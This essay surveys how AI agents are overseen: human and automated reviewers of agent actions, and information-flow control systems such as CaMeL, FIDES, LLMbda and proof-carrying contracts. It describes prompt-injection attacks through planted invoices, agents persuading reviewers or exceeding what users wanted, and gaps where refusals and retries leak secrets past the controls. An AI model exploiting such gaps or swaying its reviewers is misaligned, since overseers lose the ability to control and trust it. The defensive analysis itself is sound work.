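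Other differences should make reviewers harder to sway. They can compare the payee and amount with an invoice, while someone reading a political argument usually has no such record to check. They may also be held responsible for a mistake. And the models in the experiments were told to persuade, which an accounts assistant normally isn't. The experiments are good evidence that text from a model can change what people do, but they don't show how often it would turn a refusal into an approval.

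For routine requests, persuasion may not be the main problem. When users already approve 97% of requests, a better argument can hardly raise the rate. In the study of testers, 86.4% approved a dangerous command without any conversation to persuade them. A reviewer who approves everything has little influence, so the agent's choices become the firm's actions. Under the scoped view, all of those actions would count as authorised.

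Persuasion matters more where people do read and think, as they seem to with plans. It also matters after a refusal, as with the reviewer who turns down the $500 payment and then pays the bill by hand. The study of testers doesn't cover that case, because it recorded whether they approved the command but not what they did after refusing it.

### Leaving out the agent's explanation

An agent might also persuade an automated reviewer to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. To try to prevent this, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, including its reasons for acting, before auto mode's program sees a request. The program still receives the user's messages and the exact actions.

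This narrows the channel without reducing it to a short list, and it seems to help. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the program did worse on a set of real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When Anthropic left those out and removed the user's messages too, the program missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

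The version Anthropic chose still missed 17% of the 52 dangerous actions in that set. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the program recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Removing the agent's text and tool output also makes some actions harder to judge. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the program can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Similarly, a reviewer at the firm who saw the $500 request without the assistant's explanation would need to find the invoice to learn where the figure came from.

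## What has been proved about information flow in AI agent systems?

Anthropic's automated reviewer is a language model that judges actions without the agent's explanations, and it misses some dangerous ones. *Information-flow control* uses a fixed rule instead. Software labels each piece of data, copies the labels to anything it computes from that data, and blocks any action that would send data somewhere its labels don't allow.

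Several groups have proved theorems about agents that follow such rules. Most of this work is about stopping a malicious email from steering the agent or a secret from getting out. The firm's auditor instead wants to know whether the assistant's own behaviour changed what anyone outside sees.

### Secret data and untrusted data

Agent systems usually give data two kinds of label. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes their simplest form, in which *confidentiality* labels mark data as public or secret and *integrity* labels mark it as trusted or untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind.

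| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's bank balance | Secret | Trusted |
| A supplier's invoice | Public | Untrusted |
| A payment plan based on both | Secret | Untrusted |

The secret label stops the assistant from emailing the plan to the supplier, and the untrusted label stops it from using the plan to decide where money goes.

Integrity labels matter even when the attacker gives the agent no instructions. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. The agent saves the invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. Every step of the agent's plan is correct, but the money goes to the attacker. A system that kept the untrusted label on the saved account number could refuse the payment.

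### What label does a model's reply get?

In ordinary code, an engineer can work out which variables affect which. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, where any word in the conversation may affect any word in the reply. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) say they think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a language model, because its workings are often impossible to interpret and the same prompt can produce different answers. They note that if a model judged access requests correctly 99% of the time, attackers could still exploit the other 1%.

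*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) takes the cautious approach of giving each reply the combined label of everything in the conversation so far. The drawback is that once the assistant has read one untrusted invoice, everything it writes in that conversation is labelled untrusted, including a payment unrelated to the invoice.

The *dual-LLM pattern*, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, avoids some of this by using two models. A privileged model plans the work and requests actions but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, such as the amount on an invoice, but can't request actions. The privileged model's conversation stays trusted, so the system has to refuse fewer actions.

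### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on this pattern. The privileged model turns the user's request into code. An interpreter runs the code and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against that tool's policy.

An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can still supply a false value to an existing step, and only the policies can catch that. As Girrens and Wang point out, the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

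CaMeL has no theorem showing that its tracking is sound, and Garby and colleagues found two gaps in it. The first concerns code that changes a variable only if a secret meets some condition. CaMeL raises the variable's label only when the change happens, so an unchanged variable keeps its public label even though its value also reveals something about the secret. Researchers have known about this type of leak since the 1970s.

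The second gap is that a refusal can reveal one bit about a secret, because whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on that secret. CaMeL retries failed attempts from a loop outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks labels, so repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes back, but without a formal guarantee.

Garby and colleagues also compared CaMeL with their own agent, Randori, on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to planted instructions. The banking part has 16 tasks, with nine attacks on each, and they repeated everything three times. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so CaMeL's totals vary.

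| Agent and model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

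The policies stopped the few attacks that had got through, but CaMeL then completed only about half as many tasks. The margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more because there were so few different tasks, but other systems have had similar drops. When Girrens and Wang turned on label checking in their agent, SPA, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because many ordinary tasks require acting on outside data.

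The low attack rates are also weaker evidence for labels than they seem. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use, so separating the plan from the data was generally enough to defeat it.

### FIDES and explicit secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, which keeps a running label for everything its planner has seen and checks each tool call against that label. FIDES can also hide data from the planner to keep the label from becoming more restrictive than necessary. Its designers report a modest loss of usefulness on AgentDojo.

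For confidentiality, FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers secrets that a program copies or computes with, but not secrets that affect only which steps the program takes.

- The assistant puts the balance in an email to a supplier. The email takes the secret label, and FIDES blocks it.
- The assistant sends the supplier a standard request for more time, but only when the balance is low. The text contains nothing secret, so explicit secrecy allows it, although a supplier who knew the assistant's habits could infer that the firm was short of money.

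Explicit secrecy is therefore a poor basis for claims about refusals, since a notice that reads only "refused" informs the reader simply by appearing.

According to Garby and colleagues, the FIDES theorem also covers only one fixed agent loop, though with any set of tools, and assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. FIDES has an option to let through values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information. Its designers left this option off in their tests.

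### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that labels every value, every conversation and the program's current position. If the program takes a branch because of a secret, everything it computes in that branch is labelled secret, so the standard request for more time would be secret too.

The main theorem is that every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies *termination-insensitive probabilistic non-interference*.

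*Non-interference* here means that if two starting points differ only in data an observer is not allowed to see, the results look the same to that observer.

*Probabilistic* means that the theorem compares the chances of each result, as in Clarkson and Schneider's definition, and not only which results are possible.

*Termination-insensitive* means that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. To define this, Garby and colleagues treat runs that never finish as missing probability. If μ(x) and ν(x) are the chances that the observer sees result x from the two starting points, the theorem guarantees that some ω exists with

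*ω(x) ≥ μ(x) and ω(x) ≥ ν(x) for every x, and the sum of all ω(x) ≤ 1*

This means taking the larger of the two chances for each result and checking that these larger chances add up to no more than 100%.

| Results if the balance is high | Results if the balance is low | Sum of the larger chances | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Done" 100% | "Done" 100% | 100% | Yes |
| "Done" 100% | "Done" 90%, "wait" 10% | 110% | No |
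| "Done" 100% | "Done" 60%, never finishes 40% | 100% | Yes |

If a program always finishes, the two sets of chances must be equal. If it might not finish, Garby and colleagues prove that the two sets differ by at most the average chance of not finishing, which is 20% in the last row.

The proof uses a modified version of the program that skips any computation the observer isn't allowed to see and puts a blank value in its place. This version behaves identically from both starting points because it never uses the data that differs between them. It also produces each visible result at least as often as the original, since a skipped computation can't get stuck. Its results therefore provide the ω that the definition requires.

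The LLMbda theorem exempts runs that never finish, and it treats a run that stops at a failed mandatory label check the same way. Whether the system blocked an action can therefore depend on a secret without violating the theorem. If a program instead tests a label and returns "refused" as an ordinary value, the theorem does cover that answer. The results the theorem compares don't record time, so a delay could still reveal a secret.

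Some tasks need an exception to the integrity rules. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill using the details in a file, the agent has to act on untrusted data. LLMbda has a command, *endorse*, that marks such data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't weaken the protection of secrets.

Endorsement weakens protection against planted data. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited the same task, in which the agent had to follow payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the system blocked this attack, but the two models Garby and colleagues tested this way completed fewer tasks (30 of 48 instead of 36, and 26 instead of 31).

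The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They apply to the actual interpreter that runs the agent, but not to the code that contacts the language model. They also assume that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities given the conversation. The theorems treat all tools and data sources as parts of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. An auditor could use the theorems to reason about values inside the system, but they don't describe outside parties such as a bank or a supplier.

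### A proof for every action

Ciliberto and colleagues come closest to the auditor's question because they compare what can happen with and without the agent running. Their gate, the *Airlock*, requires a mathematical proof with each action. The parties first sign a contract in a formal language. In one example, the contract lets a travel agency's agent commit at most €2,000 of a family's money and send a passport only to the consulate.

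The contract comes with a model of each tool, which lists every state the system might pass through while the tool runs, including changes that other people cause. Before a tool can run, the agent has to prove this:

*for every starting state the agent cannot rule out, and every state the tool might then pass through, the contract still holds*

The model must also allow at least one such state. Otherwise the agent could "prove" a call is safe because the model doesn't cover it.

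If the agent has committed €900 and wants to book a room for €1,200, the statement is false and no proof exists. The Airlock's decision doesn't depend on whether the agent made a mistake, read a malicious email or wanted a commission. A simple cap of €600 a night for three nights would also protect the budget, but it would reject one night at €900 followed by two at €500, even though the agent can prove that those bookings are safe.

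Under the stated assumptions, Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment of a run, whatever the agent does. This resembles the soundness of a gate in Ray's model, but it also covers the time a tool is running. The proof shows that the agent broke no rule in the contract, but the agent may still have had effects that the contract allows.

### What the agent adds

The comparison with and without the agent depends on three *isolation conditions*:

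- The agent can act only through calls that the Airlock runs. Nothing else it does changes the outside world, the contract's records or a tool that is already running.
- A tool receives only the input that the agent fixed when the call began.
- What happens during the call doesn't depend on the agent's computation.

Ciliberto and colleagues define a *reference execution* as a run of the same tool on the same input while none of the agent's processes is running. Other people, outside services and the host computer continue as usual. They prove in an appendix that the agent adds no effects beyond those of reference executions. Their proof resembles unwinding, the step-by-step method that Rushby used.

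1. Describe each moment by the state of five parts: the outside world, the contract's records, the running tool, the host and the agent. The first three are the protected parts.
2. Assume that no step by the agent changes a protected part.
3. Assume that if two moments match in the protected parts, any change that the world, tool or host can make to those parts from one moment is also possible from the other without the agent.
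4. Take any run of the tool with the agent present and delete the agent's steps. By step 2, this leaves the protected parts as they were. By step 3, the remaining changes can still happen. The shortened run is a reference execution that ends with the same world and records.

If the gate approves an $80 payment, the theorem shows that the assistant could not have caused anything while the payment was running that the payment tool could not have caused alone. It doesn't show what would have happened if the assistant had never requested the payment, because both cases it compares include the same call.

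The appendix's proof also covers only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. If a payment is sometimes late without the agent, the proof does not rule out that it would be late much more often with the agent.

A refused request starts no tool, so the first isolation condition applies to it directly. Under this condition, preparing and submitting the request changes neither the world nor the contract's records. This is very close to what the auditor wants to certify about the refused $500, but the theorem assumes it, so the auditor would still have to establish that the real sandbox satisfies the condition.

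The condition doesn't cover what the agent does after the refusal. If the contract included an email tool, the assistant could tell the clerk about the refusal in an approved message. Under the theorem, that message would count as an effect of the approved email call.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

Ciliberto and colleagues state their assumptions unusually clearly. Several of them concern organisations that the firm doesn't control.

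- **Tools.** Each model must include everything that can happen during a call. A model that omitted a bank fee could make a false proof of safety look valid.
- **Outside services.** The contract's records must describe the world correctly. In the payment example, the Airlock records a spending limit before it asks the provider to issue a payment instruction. This keeps spending within the budget only if the provider never charges more than the limit.
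- **Host.** The Airlock must run as designed, with a sound proof checker, and keep its passwords and memory away from the agent.
- **Time.** The main theorem assumes that each operation begins as soon as the previous one ends. An appendix allows gaps of a known maximum length by adding whatever might change during a gap to the tool models. This keeps the contract valid despite delays, but it doesn't show that an observer learns nothing from them.
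- **The parties' intentions.** A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match.

If the agent sends what it sees to an outside company that hosts the language model, that company also learns it, even if the Airlock refuses every tool call. Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties have to decide whether the company is an intended recipient.

Ciliberto and colleagues provide definitions and proofs in Lean, in a public repository that matches the code to the results. The paper doesn't list which results the code covers, so an auditor who wanted to rely on the isolation theorem would need to look for it in the repository. A computer-checked proof would confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that a particular sandbox has no unexpected internet connection. The researchers have not yet measured whether agents can find the required proofs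 quickly enough for practical work.

### Agent libOS

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that runs agents and, before an action, checks that the agent has permission for the operation and that the data is allowed to reach the recipient. For some sensitive data, a person must also approve the exact contents and recipient, and each approval works only once.

Zhang reports test results but doesn't prove a non-interference theorem. The tests found no unauthorised effects in 119 cases and no wrongful refusals in another 119. Such tests are useful for finding bugs in the software, but they can't cover every sequence of actions.

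According to Zhang, a refusal shows that the system denied one particular action, but it doesn't rule out other effects the agent could have had on the computer. Zhang also doesn't claim that the system stops a trusted recipient from forwarding data after delivery. Even a refused request can cause some activity. For example, for certain operations on Git, a system for tracking changes to code, the software runs a read-only safety check before checking whether the agent has permission.

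### Which results help with a refused action?

The table compares what each system covers. In the column on human readers, "approver" means someone who decides whether an action may run, and "recipient" means someone who sees its result.

| System | Flow it restricts | Observers covered | Timing and termination | Human readers | Parts the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted data into actions; private data to recipients | Recipients in the tool policies | No theorem; blocks can leak information through retries | Recipients with access rights | Interpreter, retry loop and policies |
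| FIDES | Untrusted data into actions; copied secrets to recipients | Recipients in the tool policies | Outside explicit secrecy | Recipients with access rights | Label tracking and policies |
| LLMbda | Any restricted data into less restricted results | Anyone whose view the labels describe | No record of time; secrets may affect whether a run finishes | Not modelled | Lean, tool library, labels and link to the model |
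| Proof-carrying contracts | The agent's activity into the world and the contract's records | No particular observer; the world as the parties define it | Limited gaps allowed; no guarantee that a call finishes | Can read accepted requests in the log; may serve as expert judges | Proof checker, Airlock, tool models and outside services |
| Agent libOS | Agent requests to resources; labelled data to recipients | Registered recipients | Records unclear outcomes as unknown | Approvers are trusted; recipients may forward data | Runtime, operator, storage and operating system |

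Proof-carrying contracts offer the most relevant argument about the refused $500 request. If the auditor can verify the isolation conditions, the request itself changed nothing in the world the contract describes. The seL4 proof covers how an operating-system kernel separates programs, so it could in principle support part of that argument, but the auditor would still have to examine the Airlock and the outside services.

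LLMbda's theorem is the more precise of the two about observers and probabilities. It could support a claim that restricted data did not affect a particular result inside the system, but not a claim that the system's decision to stop a run revealed nothing.

Agent libOS can provide evidence that an action passing through it was not executed. *APPA* (2026), a design that lets an agent continue after a block if an authority approves the specific exception, can do the same. Its theorem guarantees that no call requiring such an exception leaves the system without approval, but the guarantee does not cover what happens after the system hands the call to an outside tool.

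CaMeL and FIDES mainly address planted instructions and leaked secrets. If the firm's assistant proposed the $500 payment by its own mistake, even a perfect defence against malicious invoices would not help the auditor find out what effects the proposal had. *PerMIT* (2026) has the same limitation. It proves a theorem in Lean about protecting an agent from untrusted entries in its memory. The theorem holds whatever strategy the model follows, but it covers what reaches the agent, and the auditor is asking how the agent affects others.

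SPA is also mainly a defence against planted data, but its handling of refusals helps the auditor. It checks the whole plan before running any tool, and if the plan fails, it ends the query without telling the planner why. The planner therefore can't use the refusal to adjust its next attempt. The user still learns that the query failed.
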